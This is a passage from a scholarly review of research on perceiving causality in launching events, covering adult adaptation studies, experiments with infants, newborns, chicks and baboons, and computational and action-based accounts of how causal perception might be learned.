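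Kominsky and Scholl found that a launch still produces adaptation if A slows down at contact but keeps moving, which seems to count against this proposal. But a slightly revised proposal would fit this result: perhaps the process detects any sudden loss of speed at first contact. This would also fit all the other launch/pass results described so far, without the process representing anything about what A does to B. Kominsky and Wenig reply that stopping on contact is arguably a causal interaction too, since B stops A. B does physically stop A, but observers almost never report this, so it would be an odd basis for the impression that A makes B move.

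In comments published with Ohl and Rolfs's *eLife* paper, a reviewer questioned what the observers' responses showed. Observers could answer only "launch" or "pass", so "launch" might mean only that they had not seen a pass. It is also uncertain whether passing looks non-causal. In a 2019 study by Bechlivanidis and colleagues, people often had a strong causal impression of such events until they had seen a clear launch. Ohl and Rolfs replied that their observers had a full practice session that included clear launches, and that in other studies causal impressions weakened steadily as overlap increased. They had avoided asking about causes because such questions introduce their own biases.

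Kominsky and Wenig's launch/push test partly addresses this worry. Both discs move in every event, so adaptation can't simply be making people see one moving object instead of two. But people see both launching and pushing as causal, so the test shows that vision distinguishes two kinds of causal event, not that it distinguishes causal events from non-causal ones.

Some of the evidence conflicts. In 2015, Arnold and colleagues showed observers discs that travelled in a circle and bounced, and asked whether the bounces looked soft or hard. The aftereffect moved with the objects instead of staying at one retinal location, and they concluded that people had adapted to how "squishy" the objects looked. Ohl and Rolfs attribute the discrepancy to the different task and displays. The reviewer also pointed out that adaptation to squishiness would not obviously depend on the direction of motion. In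 2018, Gallagher and Arnold found adaptation after events in which A stopped short of B by the length of A's radius. That adaptation didn't depend on retinal location either, so it may have been a response bias. Alternatively, as Kominsky and Wenig note, a small gap at high speed may still look like a launch.

A further difficulty concerns which object is the cause. In a launch, A is the agent and B is the object acted on. But adaptation persists when the two discs swap colours, so the process cannot be tracking the red disc in particular as the agent. It might still register that there is an agent, which would distinguish launches from passes. *Adaptation-Induced Reversal of Causal Agent–Patient Relationships in Visual Separation Events* (Hwang, Ju and Kim, 2026) reports that when two objects separate, adaptation can reverse which one seems to act on the other, which suggests that adaptation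 can affect these roles in at least some causal events.

### Recognising a push

Rips (2011) argued in *Causation From Perception*, two years before the first adaptation study, that the evidence gave no reason to prefer Michotte's theory to a simpler one. In the simpler theory, people store representations of events such as pushing and pulling in long-term memory. A launching display triggers one of these representations, and the observer classifies the display as a push much as they would classify an object as a cup or a dog. Rips reviewed work on infants, animals, brain damage, context and individual differences, and found that none of it favoured Michotte's theory.

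This theory can easily accommodate a quick, irresistible impression, because people can't help recognising a cup either. It has more trouble explaining why retinal location matters. People recognise a cup on the left or the right of their view, so a memory of pushing should also be available wherever the push appears. The memory should also apply to both leftward and rightward pushes, but adaptation to launches hardly carries over to the opposite direction.

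However, Rips's theory needs some visual process to supply the pattern that triggers the memory. That process could be specific to a location and a direction, and it could be the part that adapts, with the causal classification coming later. Kominsky and Wenig's own conclusion is surprisingly close to this. They propose that people perceive a set of features that always accompanies causality, but that these features may not carry the causal content people need for drawing inferences. They still call this causal perception because the process has so far responded only to causal events.

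Dinh and Danks (2020), in *Causal Pluralism in Philosophy*, doubt that perceiving and inferring causes differ as deeply as they seem to. They argue that the apparent split in people's concepts of causation comes from differences in how psychologists study the two. This is a reasonable worry about comparisons between ratings of moving discs and judgements about statistics, but it applies less well to the difference between two retinal locations within a single experiment, where the observers, displays and question are the same.

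### Physical plausibility and uncertain vision

A separate line of research asks whether causal reports reflect a comparison between what people see and what they expect to happen. When two smooth discs collide off-centre, B leaves along the line that joins their centres at the moment of contact. If both discs have diameter D, and A's path is offset from B's centre by a distance d, the angle θ between A's path and B's path is given by

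sin θ = d / D

For discs 10 mm wide, an offset of 5 mm sends B off at 30 degrees, and an offset of 6 mm at about 37 degrees. An observer who misjudges the offset by a millimetre will expect a noticeably different direction. If causal impressions depend on this expectation, people should accept physically wrong directions more readily when they are less certain about what they saw.

In *Contact angle uncertainty influences perceived causality in launching events*, Duan, Eicke-Kanani and colleagues measured how each participant perceived the point of contact and found that uncertainty about the angle influenced perceived causality. This fits the finding by Eicke-Kanani, Tatai and colleagues about uncertainty over a moving object's path.

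Maninger, Eicke-Kanani and colleagues (2026), in *Perception of causality depends on sensory uncertainties and biases in collision events*, asked 32 people to watch A's movement and predict where B would go, to watch a whole launch and estimate where A had started, and to rate how causal similar launches looked. For all but two participants, ratings tended to fall as B's direction became less plausible. A single Bayesian model, which weights noisy observations and expectations by their reliability, could account for each person's predictions and ratings. There was also a small sign that people reasoned backwards, because their estimates of where A had started shifted slightly when B left in an implausible direction, as if to make the collision more plausible.

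Vision itself has to interpret uncertain signals, and many vision scientists use Bayesian models to describe ordinary perception of depth or motion. Such a model of causal reports can therefore show what information goes into them, but not whether the visual system or later reasoning combines it. Ratings probably involve both. In *Seeing, hearing, and feeling causation*, for example, people judged launches more causal when they could also feel a force, and sounds and vibrations raised their judgements further, with the second sense adding the most. Vision alone could not have produced these increases.

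Ratings and adaptation also seem to measure different things. Ratings fall when a collision looks physically implausible. Yet exposure to triggering in which B moves three times as fast as A, which no simple collision could produce, still adapts the perception of ordinary launches. One explanation is that an early visual process detects launch-like events regardless of their detailed physics, and that later processes, which may be visual or cognitive, respond to plausibility. No experiment has yet tested this directly by measuring ratings and adaptation in the same people with the same displays.

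### Early processing and its possible origins

Even if vision has its own process for detecting launches, that process could be learned, as automatic reading is. Its link to retinal location doesn't rule this out, because learning can produce abilities tied to a location. Adults who practise a difficult visual discrimination in one part of their field of view often improve mainly in that part.

Direction doesn't settle the matter either. Some cells in a rabbit's retina, only two or three connections away from the cells that detect light, respond to a particular direction of motion. Ohl and Rolfs say this raises the possibility that vision detects launches surprisingly early, but a later process could use these signals as its input. They also cite recordings from monkeys suggesting that a brain area involved in movement contributes to the perception of causality, so that perception may not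 depend on vision alone.

Ohl and Rolfs suggest that having a separate process for each direction lets vision adjust each one to how often events in that direction occur. Objects tend to fall vertically, for instance, while collisions along the ground are mostly horizontal. If Ohl and Rolfs are right, experience shapes these processes throughout life. Experience may also have created them, or it may only tune something already present at birth. Adaptation experiments on adults cannot separate these possibilities, because the participants have already had decades of visual experience.

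If vision processes launching and entraining separately, one could be innate and the other learned, or they could emerge at different ages from different kinds of experience. For example, a baby might often feel and see its own hand push a toy along long before it sees many clean collisions. Evidence that newborns respond to launching therefore wouldn't show whether entraining is innate or learned. There may even be more than two processes, because Kominsky and Wenig can't tell whether the launch/pass and launch/push tests measure adaptation to the same features of a launch.

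## What infants, newborns and animals show

Evidence that causal perception is innate has to come from infants, newborns and animals with little experience of the world.

In its strong form, Michotte's thesis says that people are born with a visual mechanism that picks out launches and similar events, which Saxe and Carey call a "perceptual input analyzer", and that every later idea of cause comes from it. On this view, a farmer who thinks that sowing a field causes the crop is extending an idea that came from seeing objects push each other. Michotte applied this view even to people's own actions, whereas Maine de Biran thought that the idea of cause began with the feeling of effort.

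The weak form is only the claim that people are born sensitive to launches. This sensitivity could be one of several sources of causal thinking, and at first it might not involve any idea of cause. The weak form could therefore be true even if the strong form is false.

### Playing a launch backwards

Infants could notice a pause or a gap in a launch, as four-month-olds do, without seeing the launch as causal. In 1987, Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble designed an experiment to find out whether six-month-olds represent one object as acting on the other. It worked as follows:

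1. One group of infants watched object A launch object B, over and over, until they looked for less time.
2. Another group watched the same movements with a half-second pause at contact.
3. Each group then saw its own film played backwards. B now moved first, in the opposite direction, and A moved off after B reached it.
4. The experimenters compared how much each group's looking recovered.

Playing the film backwards changed the direction and order of the movements equally for both groups. The objects, speeds, distances and timing at contact stayed the same within each group. The second group saw the pause in both films. But in the launch, the reversal also swapped the causal roles, so that B made A move. Baillargeon reasons that if infants were sensitive to causality, the reversed launch should interest them more than the reversed event with a pause, and it did.

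This is the best evidence that infants see more in a launch than a sequence of movements. However, without the pause, infants might see a single movement in one direction, and reversing that might be more striking than reversing two separate movements.

The samples were also small. Kominsky and Carey (2024) consider the effect robust in *Infants' representations of michottean triggering events*, but the two experiments they cite tested only 50 infants in total. Leslie and Keeble tested 34 and found a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Bélanger and Desrochers (2001) tested 16, who reacted more to a reversed launch than to a reversed event with a gap, but not reliably more than to a reversed event with a pause.

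Kominsky and Carey's own attempt gave a weaker result. They showed 16 infants launches in which object A moved three times as fast as object B, then a reversed launch in which both moved at the same speed. The infants' looking time did not reliably increase when the launch was reversed. Kominsky and Carey estimated that they would need almost four times as many infants for a reliable comparison with the pause condition.

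### What changes around six months

Another test is whether infants, like adults, group a launch with a pause and a launch with a gap as non-causal. Replacing the pause with a gap changes two features of the event, while removing the pause changes only one, so an infant who attended only to these features should find the first change at least as interesting. But six-month-olds' looking recovers when an event changes from non-causal to causal, and not when one non-causal event replaces another.

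Infants seem to group events this way only from about six months, as Leslie Cohen and Geoffrey Amsel found in 1998. Meewis, Barezzi and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons (Papio papio)*, interpret this research as showing that infants first respond to the pause or the gap, and only later to causality. With real toys instead of simple shapes, infants have shown the causal grouping only at ten months.

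Cohen concluded that infants construct causal perception from simpler perceptions of space and time. A nativist can reply that a capacity may appear late without being learned, as teeth do. Younger infants might also see the causal difference but fail to show it in this test, and lifelike toys might distract older infants. These replies are reasonable, but they make the nativist thesis hard to test. If an innate capacity can appear at any age, the appearance of causal perception at six months is not evidence that it is innate.

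### Infants also consider what the objects are

The strong form of Michotte's thesis is easier to test. If all causal ideas come from a mechanism that responds only to patterns of movement, infants' first causal perceptions should not depend on what kind of object is moving. Michotte found that adults could see a wooden ball launch a circle of light, although they knew this was impossible.

Infants, however, take account of what the objects are. In a design William Ball introduced in 1973, an object rolls behind a screen, and another object at the far edge of the screen then moves away. Once infants are used to this, the experimenter removes the screen. Infants look longer if the first object stops short of the second than if the two touch, which suggests they had assumed contact. Six-month-olds show this effect with ordinary objects but not with people, presumably because they know a person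 can start moving without a push.

Infants of six and a half months also seem to expect a smaller object to have a smaller effect. Laura Kotovsky and Renée Baillargeon showed them a cylinder that rolled down a ramp and knocked a toy bug halfway across a stage. They then used a larger or smaller cylinder, and the bug travelled all the way across. The infants looked longer when the smaller cylinder knocked it that far.

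Infants also see causes in events where nothing gets pushed. Paul Muentener and Susan Carey showed eight-month-olds a hand that went behind a screen. A box on the other side then either collapsed or lit up in a new colour and played a tune. With the screen gone, infants looked longer if the hand stopped short of the box than if it touched the box. They made no such distinction when a toy train replaced the hand.

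Even younger infants seem to understand some actions in this way. Liu (2019) found that three-month-olds looked longer at a person who reached for an object inefficiently than at one who reached efficiently, but only when the object changed on contact. The difference disappeared when a short gap in space and time separated the action from its effect. The clearest evidence for launching comes from infants about three months older.

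Saxe and Carey argue that these findings undermine the strong thesis. If causal ideas began with launching, there should be an age at which infants see launches as causal but can't yet use other causal knowledge. Nobody has found one. A defender of Michotte could reply that the visual mechanism comes first but infants have combined it with other knowledge by six months. Saxe and Carey accept that separate mechanisms could merge this early. But on present evidence, launching doesn't seem to be the only source of causal ideas, or even the earliest.

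### Infants treat launching and entraining differently

Michotte thought that launching and entraining depended on the same innate mechanism. Kominsky, with Yiping Li and Susan Carey, tested whether ten-month-olds draw the same conclusions from both. They relied on an earlier finding that infants seem surprised when an object turns out to be hollow, but only if it has at least two signs of life, such as fur and the ability to move by itself. If infants think something else made a furry object move, the object has only one sign of life, so they should not be surprised that it is hollow.

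In the first experiment, 16 infants saw two puppets, one furry and one feathered. One puppet moved by itself, while a person's hand moved the other in a tray. When a person turned the puppets over to show that they were hollow, infants looked at the one that had moved by itself for an average of 33.8 seconds and at the other for 23.3. They apparently understood that the hand had caused the second puppet's movement.

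Launching did not have this effect. Another 16 infants saw one of the puppets launch the other, and then looked about equally long at the hollow launcher (30.7 seconds) and the hollow launched puppet (28.6 seconds). In a third experiment, 32 infants saw a launch between a furry puppet and a plain box. They looked longer at the hollow puppet than at the hollow box, whichever had launched the other. Infants therefore seemed to treat a launched puppet as if it had moved by itself.

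The comparison was imperfect because the agent was a person in the entraining event but a puppet or a box in the launches, and the entrained puppet moved much more than the launched one. Still, in a 2011 study by Jessica Cicchino and colleagues, ten-month-olds were also not surprised when a launched object later moved by itself, although fourteen-month-olds were.

Role reversal gives the opposite pattern. Bélanger and Desrochers found that six-month-olds notice when the roles in a launch are swapped, but not when the roles in entraining are. So infants seem to know which object acts on which in a launch but not in entraining, yet they use only entraining to decide whether an object can move by itself. This is hard to reconcile with a single innate mechanism and fits better with the adult adaptation results, in which launching and entraining adapted separately.

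### Infants and triggering

Kominsky and Carey studied how infants see triggering. Earlier work had shown that infants of seven to nine months distinguish launches from events in which object B leaves three times as fast as object A arrived. They didn't react the same way when A was three times as fast as B. A pause at contact removed this asymmetry, as it does in adults.

In the new study, Kominsky and Carey first tested infants' sensitivity to direction. Even in a glancing collision, an object at rest can't move off at a right angle to the path of the object that hit it. They showed 64 infants, aged seven and a half to nine and a half months, either a horizontal launch or the same event with a half-second pause. Each infant then saw one of two new events with the same timing. In one, both objects moved vertically. In the other, the first object moved vertically and the second moved sideways.

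Infants who had watched launches looked at the right-angled event for 16.1 seconds and at the vertical launch for 9.4, even though the vertical launch changed the direction of both objects and the right-angled event left B's movement unchanged. They therefore seemed to respond to how the objects' movements related to each other. Infants who had watched events with a pause showed no reliable difference (13.6 and 16.5 seconds). The contrast between the two groups was only just significant (p = 0.038), and it was no longer significant (p = 0.07) when the researchers excluded one more infant with an extreme looking time.

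Infants can therefore tell triggering from launching, but it's less clear whether they see triggering as causal. Kominsky and Carey showed 60 infants aged six to eight months an event in which object B left fast, either with or without a pause before it moved, and then reversed the roles. The infants looked at the reversed event for 11.4 seconds without the pause and 10.5 seconds with it, so they showed no sign of noticing a swap of causal roles. Adults, by contrast, readily describe triggering as causal.

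This result is also evidence against the alternative explanation of Leslie and Keeble's experiment, which is that reversals are more striking whenever there is no pause. If that were right, infants should have reacted strongly to reversed triggering as well. The evidence is only partial, because the sudden change in speed might itself divide triggering into two movements.

It is also unclear how broad infants' category of launching is. Bursting and the tool effect are subject to the same physical limits on speed and direction as launching, and Kominsky and Carey suggest that role reversals in these events could show whether infants represent collisions in general.

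### Six months of looking at the world

The earliest expectations about launches that experimenters can detect in infants fit several laws of mechanics. Nativists see this as a sign that the expectations are built in, but the infants in these studies have already spent months watching things move.

Saxe and Carey concluded in 2006 that there was no good evidence that the launching mechanism is innate, and no direct evidence that it isn't. By six months, infants have presumably seen many launches and other causal events. They could have learned to see these as causal by generalising from the effort they feel when they move things, or from which events reliably follow others. Deon Benton has since used computer simulations to explore how learning might produce the results seen in infants.

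Nativists mainly reply that infants see too few clean collisions to learn from. Kominsky and Carey think a baby of six to eight months is unlikely to have seen enough. They cite a study by Cicchino and colleagues, which suggests that infants see many entraining-like events but very few billiard-ball collisions. They acknowledge that more recordings from cameras worn by infants could test this.

Infants might not need to see many clean collisions if they could extend what they learn from pushing and carrying. But if they learned about launches by analogy with pushes, one would expect them to draw similar conclusions from launching and entraining, and they don't seem to.

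Saxe and Carey suggest that the concept of cause might be innate without being part of vision, a possibility that neither Michotte nor Maine de Biran considered. The concept could belong to a central system that combines what infants see, what they feel when they act and which events occur together. Early perception of launches would then be partly a product of the concept instead of its source.

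### Newborns prefer launches

Researchers can remove months of experience by testing newborns. Mascalzoni tested 40 babies between 8 and 76 hours old for *Origins of Sensitivity to Physical Causality and Animacy*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Padua. The published version is *The cradle of causal reasoning* (Mascalzoni, Vallortigara et al., 2013).

Each baby sat in front of a screen that showed two looping animations side by side, and the experimenters measured how long the baby looked at each. Every animation contained two identical grey discs.

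| Animations compared | Babies | Share of looking time |
|---|---|---|
| A launch, and the same movements in the opposite order, so that B leaves before A sets off | 16 | 59% to the launch |
| A launch, and a launch with a one-second pause at contact | 12 | 63% to the launch |
| Two events in which B leaves at a right angle, one without a pause and one with a one-second pause | 12 | 39% to the event without a pause |

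All three shares differed reliably from 50%. Mascalzoni argues that newborns are sensitive to physical causality. If they simply liked movement without a pause, they should have preferred it in the right-angled events too, but there they preferred the pause.

A simpler explanation, however, is that newborns like smooth movement in a straight line. In a launch, one disc stops where an identical disc starts, so a baby's gaze can follow what looks like a single movement across the screen. Reversing the order or adding a pause breaks up this movement. In the right-angled events, neither animation has a straight path, so this preference can't favour either. The last experiment therefore rules out a preference for continuous timing alone, but not a preference for smooth, straight movement.

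Neither explanation predicts that newborns would prefer the pause in the right-angled events, and Mascalzoni offers no firm reason for the preference. Kominsky and Carey say this makes the experiments hard to interpret.

A nativist could use the odd result as evidence for nativism. Newborns' eyes follow moving objects in small jumps, and Mascalzoni notes that a pause should give them time to catch up. If newborns generally find pauses easier to watch, something about the launch must have attracted them enough to outweigh this advantage. But they could still have been attracted by the straight path. A better control would be a display with smooth, straight movement and no causal impression, such as passing, but none of the three newborn experiments included one.

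The groups were small, and all the babies came from one maternity ward. The results exclude another 16 babies, mostly because they did not stay alert. In the comparison of the two orders of movement, the average preference for the launch was reliable, but the number of babies who preferred it, 12 out of 16, was not.

The newborn results are also hard to reconcile with those from older infants. If babies see launches as causal within days of birth, it is odd that infants of four or five months don't group events by causality. Meewis and colleagues suggest that newborns are sensitive to the visual features that distinguish launches, and that causal grouping develops later. A nativist could instead attribute the difference to the methods, since grouping events requires memory and comparison, while preferring one does not.

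The 2013 paper cautiously proposes a mechanism that is "possibly innate" and responds to the combined effect of certain cues in space and time. This proposal is close to the weak form of Michotte's thesis. It also leaves room for learning, because an innate preference for smooth movement would lead babies to watch collisions closely and perhaps learn from them.

### Chicks hatched in the dark

Experimenters can control a chick's experience more completely than a baby's. Mascalzoni hatched domestic chicks in darkness and tested them on their second day of life. Each chick stood in the middle of a corridor with a screen at each end, and the experimenters recorded which screen it stayed near during a six-minute test.

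The chicks showed no preference. In the first experiment, 61 chicks spent 48.6% of their choosing time near a launch and the rest near a launch with a two-second pause. In the second, 76 chicks spent 48.4% near a launch and the rest near a passing display, and a further 47 never chose either side. These samples were much larger than the newborn ones, so a strong preference would probably have been detectable. But Mascalzoni points out that chicks might see the difference without preferring either display.

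A different method gave a positive result. Soon after hatching, chicks imprint, which means they become attached to a moving object, normally their mother. Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara (2010), in *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks*, showed chicks one object launching another of a different colour and then let them choose between the two. The chicks preferred the object that had done the launching.

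Both objects had started from rest, travelled the same distance and stopped, so the chicks couldn't have chosen by the amount of movement. The order of movement doesn't explain the preference either, because it disappeared when there was a pause at contact, even though A still moved first. This suggests that the chicks treated A as moving by itself and B as moving because A touched it.

Nativists treat this as important evidence. The MIT Press Reader's *Born Knowing* calls chicks and human newborns "Aristotelian creatures", because Aristotle thought that self-generated movement was the mark of living things. It also suggests that the mechanism is ancient. But Kominsky and colleagues report that a 2019 study by Justin and Samantha Wood failed to replicate the chick result. They add that even if the result is real, it may reflect a specialised part of imprinting that helps chicks find their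 mother, and may reveal little about human infants.

### Baboons tell the events apart

If humans inherited causal perception from distant ancestors, other primates might have it too. Meewis and colleagues tested 39 human adults and 23 Guinea baboons, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 30 million years ago. The baboons could enter touch-screen booths whenever they liked. They watched a short video, then touched one of two coloured shapes, earning grains of wheat for a correct answer.

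The experiment used four events: a launch, a launch with a pause, a launch with a gap, and a launch with both. The participants first learned to touch one shape after the launch and another after the event with both a pause and a gap. The experimenters then added the events with only a pause or only a gap. In the causal condition, the correct shape for these was the one used for the event with both, so one shape stood for causal events and the other for non-causal ones. In the control condition, the correct shape was the one used for the launch.

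An event with only a pause or only a gap differs by one feature from the launch, which has neither, and by one feature from the double interruption, which has both. Someone who notices only pauses and gaps should therefore find the two groupings about equally hard to learn, while someone who sees causality should find the causal grouping easier.

Human adults learned the causal grouping more easily, but baboons did not. The baboons could tell the events apart, but Meewis and colleagues conclude that they did so by attending to the pauses and gaps rather than to causality. Pigeons in an earlier study also relied on simple visual features. Chimpanzees may be different, since in one experiment a clearly causal bounce affected how they saw an ambiguous event nearby.

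The baboon result does not refute the claim that humans are born with causal perception, because the capacity could have evolved after the two lineages separated. Baboons might also perceive causality without using it to sort videos for food. The human advantage could also have come from people putting the causal events into words and remembering the rule that way. When asked afterwards how they had sorted the videos, 13 of the 39 people mentioned causality.

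The result is also hard to explain with a simple learning account. The baboons were between 4 and 23 years old and had spent their lives among moving objects and other baboons. If ordinary visual experience were enough to make any primate see launches as causal, these baboons should see them that way. A learning theorist would have to argue that baboons see the wrong kinds of events, or that human brains learn something different from the same events.

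## How causal perception could be learned

Guinea baboons spend years watching objects move and still don't seem to categorize launching events by causality. If people learn to do this, a theory has to explain what they learn from and how. Researchers have developed three such theories in some detail.

In the associative theory, infants learn which visible features go with which kinds of event, so their expectations should depend on surface features. For example, an infant who has learned that things with legs can act at a distance should expect the same of a box with legs. In the tracking theory, infants learn to keep an interesting object in view, and their eye movements come to anticipate where it will go. They should do well only when everything relevant is visible. In the action theory, people match what they see to their own experience of pushing and being pushed, so practice at handling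 objects should produce causal perception, but watching alone should not.

### Association

Benton (2023), in *How infants learn about people and object causal action*, used a small neural network to reproduce a 1995 experiment by Spelke, Phillips and Woodward. In that experiment, seven-month-olds looked longer when one object set another in motion without touching it than when the two touched, but made no such distinction when the events involved people. Spelke and her colleagues attributed this to core knowledge. Benton objects that seven months is long enough to learn the difference. The people, unlike the objects, had also danced and wiggled while the infants were getting used to them, so the infants may have responded to the wiggling.

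The network doesn't receive pictures. Its input is a set of numbers that Benton chose by hand:

- Two groups of units identify the two people or objects, each by an arbitrary pattern.
- Two more groups record whether each of them has legs. All the people do and none of the objects do.
- Eight units in a row mark the current position of whichever one is moving.

The network has to reproduce the identities and the legs and predict the next position. It has 12 units between input and output, and a copy of their previous activity serves as short-term memory.

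Benton trained the network on 48 events, repeated 600 times, to represent an infant's experience before the experiment. In 16 events, one person touched another, who then moved, so the active position ran from 1 to 8 without a break. In another 16, one person made another move from a distance, and the active position jumped from 3 to 6. In the last 16, one object touched another and made it move; no object ever acted at a distance. Benton then habituated the network to new people or new objects, but without movement, because a screen had hidden the crucial moment from the infants.

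In the test, the size of the network's error stood for looking time. For objects, the average error was 65.6 without contact and 51.4 with it. For people, it was 54.3 without contact and 55.8 with it. This matches the infants' pattern and follows from the training. When there were no legs, position 4 always followed position 3, so a jump to position 6 produced a large error. When there were legs, positions 4 and 6 were equally common after position 3.

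*An associative-learning account of how infants learn about causal action* (Benton, 2024) extends the approach to four classic studies of what infants expect of living and non-living things: the 1995 experiment, two studies by Rebecca Saxe, Susan Carey and colleagues (2005 and 2007), and one by Markson and Spelke (2006). Benton concludes that association alone is enough to explain the results.

### What the inputs already supply

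That conclusion depends on how much the inputs simplify the task. An infant has to find the useful feature in a cluttered scene, whereas the network receives it as a unit that perfectly predicts which things can act at a distance. Benton acknowledges that legs may not be the feature infants use, and suggests giving legs to some objects and removing them from some people in training. Under the theory, learning also need not start from nothing, because infants may have a few inborn preferences, such as for faces and movement.

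The inputs also divide each scene into two separate things, which is a large part of what core knowledge of objects is supposed to do. The way they represent movement leaves out most of what matters in Michotte's displays. Only one position is active at a time, so the network would receive the same input whether A launched B or slid over B and continued. None of the events includes a pause at contact either. The model therefore shows how infants who can already pick out objects and follow their movements could learn who can act at a distance, but not how they could come to see a launch as causal.

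In the 2023 simulations, either both things had legs or neither did. Infants see cases all the time where only one does, and Liu notes that from six months they expect a hand to move an object only by touching it. So infants can't judge whether contact is needed just from whether the thing causing the motion has legs or belongs to a person. They must also take account of the thing being moved.

One of Benton's two predictions from the model is that infants younger than seven months should not distinguish contact from its absence, for people or for objects. To represent younger infants, Benton halved the training, cut the number of intermediate units from 12 to 8 and made each weight adjustment much smaller. These networks had an average error of about 443 for every kind of event, compared with 57 in the "older" networks. Networks with errors that large have learned very little, so the prediction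 does not distinguish association from any other theory in which young infants know less.

The other, more useful prediction is that if infants rely on legs, a person with the bottom half of an object should seem unable to act at a distance, and an object with legs should seem able to. Benton reports that the network behaved this way. But the printed averages for legless people show the opposite (50.9 without contact and 63.6 with it), perhaps because someone swapped the labels. Somers, in *Benton leads study on infants' understanding of causal action*, describes plans to test infants of 4, 7 and 11 months with such hybrid figures.

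Even a clear result might not settle whether the effect is learned. Benton argues that core knowledge should not depend on surface features, but an innate system for representing agents would still need some way to recognise them. If legs were among its cues, infants would respond to legs without having learned what legs are associated with, so the age at which the effect appears would matter as much as the effect itself.

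### Keeping an object in view

Schlesinger and Barto (1999), in *Optimal Control Methods for Simulating the Perception of Causality in Young Infants*, tested how far a learner could get without predicting events. Their network controls a simulated eye that sees a square window, 20 units wide, on a display 100 units wide. A block moves across the display from left to right. At each moment the network chooses whether to move the eye a large or small step in either direction or keep it still. It earns a reward for each moment the block is in view, and a smaller one if only part of the block is visible. Through trial and error, the network gradually comes to favour the movements that earn the most reward.

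Schlesinger and Barto trained the network on two events. In one, the block passed behind a screen and came out on the other side. In the other, there was no screen, and the block hit a wall and stayed there. They then tested the network on a combination it had not been trained on, in which the block went behind the screen but its path was blocked by a wall visible above and below the screen.

Without a wall, the eye reached the far edge of the screen 8.9 time steps before the block did. With the wall, it got there 18.9 steps after an unobstructed block would have appeared. The network therefore behaved as if the wall would stop the block. But the wall might have disrupted tracking only because it was unfamiliar, so Schlesinger and Barto ran a control in which the wall stood further back and the block passed in front of it. In 44 of 50 runs, the eye moved ahead about 10 steps early with or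 without the wall. In the other six, the wall interrupted tracking even though it was not in the block's way.

In the last version, the wall was so short that the screen hid it completely. The network saw the wall briefly before the screen appeared, and it had extra units that could serve as memory. It used neither, and the eye moved ahead 7.3 steps early whether or not the wall was there.

Neil Berthier and colleagues found the same pattern in nine-month-old infants. The infants held back when they could see part of an obstructing wall, looked ahead when the wall was out of the way, and ignored a wall that was completely hidden. The system matches this pattern without any representation of a hidden block, which suggests that infants who look to the right place at the right time may be following a well-practised routine rather than reasoning about what is behind the screen.

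The comparison has limits. Schlesinger and Barto discarded every run in which the network failed to master both training events within 300 trials (36 of 86 runs in the main study). They also note that training did not reward the use of memory, so the failure with the hidden wall may reflect the task more than the theory. Infants do seem to remember hidden obstacles in some tests. In Baillargeon's studies from the 1980s, infants of six to eight months looked longer when an object seemed to roll through a box they had seen placed behind a screen. Schlesinger and Barto concede that their model may not explain why infants look longer at impossible events.

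The tracking theory also explains little about launching. In the model, a wall stops a block, but no object sets another moving. A learner that only needs to keep its target in sight has good reason to learn about things that stop the target, so the theory makes it harder to explain why adults almost never see B stop A.

Tracking may matter more as a starting point. Newborns' preference for launches could be a preference for smooth, straight movement. An infant who follows such movement will often shift its gaze from one object to another at the moment of contact, and so will see many collisions while looking directly at them. The network needed a similar bias, which its designers supplied by making the block the most conspicuous thing on the display and rewarding the network for seeing it.

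### Matching what is seen to what has been felt

The action theory is mainly the work of Peter White, who argues in *The role of activity in visual impressions of causality* (2006) that causal understanding begins with people's own actions on objects and extends from there. When someone pushes a cup, they know what movement they are making, feel the force at their hand and see the cup move. Memory stores all of this together. When the person later sees a similar pattern of movement, the stored memory supplies the information that vision lacks, and they see one thing push another.

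The idea that people learn causal perception by acting on objects explains why they see causation run only one way. A hand and a cup exert equal forces on each other, but the person experiences the event as something they do to the cup. *Visual impressions of pushing and pulling* (White, 2012) adds that an innate visual mechanism would not explain this asymmetry, because evolution could just as easily have produced a mechanism that showed both forces.

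The 2012 paper also tests a prediction that distinguishes the theory from competing ones. Michotte thought that A's movement extends to B, and Alan Leslie proposed an innate module in which a moving object carries force and passes it on. Both theories require the cause to be the object that moves first. But when someone flicks away a fly that has landed on their hand, the hand is the cause even though it moves second.

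White turned this into a display in which object A approaches a stationary object B. At contact, both move back the way A came, but B soon slows to a halt while A continues. Most observers who described the display in their own words said that B pushed A away. In another experiment, observers rated similar displays on a scale from −100 (A pulls B) to 100 (B pushes A). The average ratings ranged from 19 to 32 when B slowed down quickly. They were about −43 when the two objects stayed together and moved slowly, as one would expect if the display looked like a hand grasping something and pulling it back.

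The averages for pushing are modest, although White found the impression vivid. They still count against any theory in which the cause must move first, but they are weaker evidence that the impression comes from touch. People have also seen animals and other people, such as goalkeepers, knock things away, and a memory built from sight alone would fit the display equally well. White accepts that a nativist could also add a second module for this pattern.

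### Adding touch to a launch

If the impression of causality draws on felt force, feeling a force should strengthen it. Chase and colleagues tested this in *Seeing, hearing, and feeling causation*, using a motorised handle. Participants held the handle while watching a blue train approach a red one. For as long as the red train moved, the handle pushed their hand sideways with a constant force of 3 newtons, about the weight of an empty mug. They then chose between two statements: the blue train caused the red train to move, or the red train moved by itself.

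In the first experiment, 18 people judged events with pauses of up to 600 ms, and events in which the red train left up to 84 ms before the blue one reached it. Each person saw every version 12 times with the force and 12 times without. Across the events with a pause, the force roughly tripled the odds of a causal answer. It also increased causal answers when the red train left early, even though the force then began before the trains could have touched. One participant said that the handle's movement "seemed to overwrite the visual cues". Others moved their own hand when they expected the red train to go and noticed whether the handle was late, so at least their answers were partly judgements about timing.

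The second experiment tested whether touch had a special effect. Another 19 people judged launches with every combination of force, vibration and sound added to the visual display. Any addition increased causal answers, and the type made little difference. A statistical model that distinguished only between one signal and several fitted the answers better than a model that counted the signals.

This result is hard to reconcile with White's view that touch is the source of the causal impression, which implies that a felt force should strengthen the impression more than a beep does. Chase and colleagues prefer the explanation that people judge, in effect, whether everything they sense came from a single collision. The more signals arrive together, the less likely it is that they did so by chance. An earlier study by Guski and Troje supports this explanation, because even a change of colour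 at the right moment made launches seem more causal.

Touch had a slight advantage over sound in the third experiment. Twenty-two people rated launches between simulated billiard balls on a scale from 1 to 9. A vibration that felt like a real impact raised ratings by 0.77 points, and the recorded click of two balls raised them by 0.61. An unrealistic vibration still added 0.54, while an unrealistic tone added only 0.08, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the two unrealistic signals may have differed in other ways.

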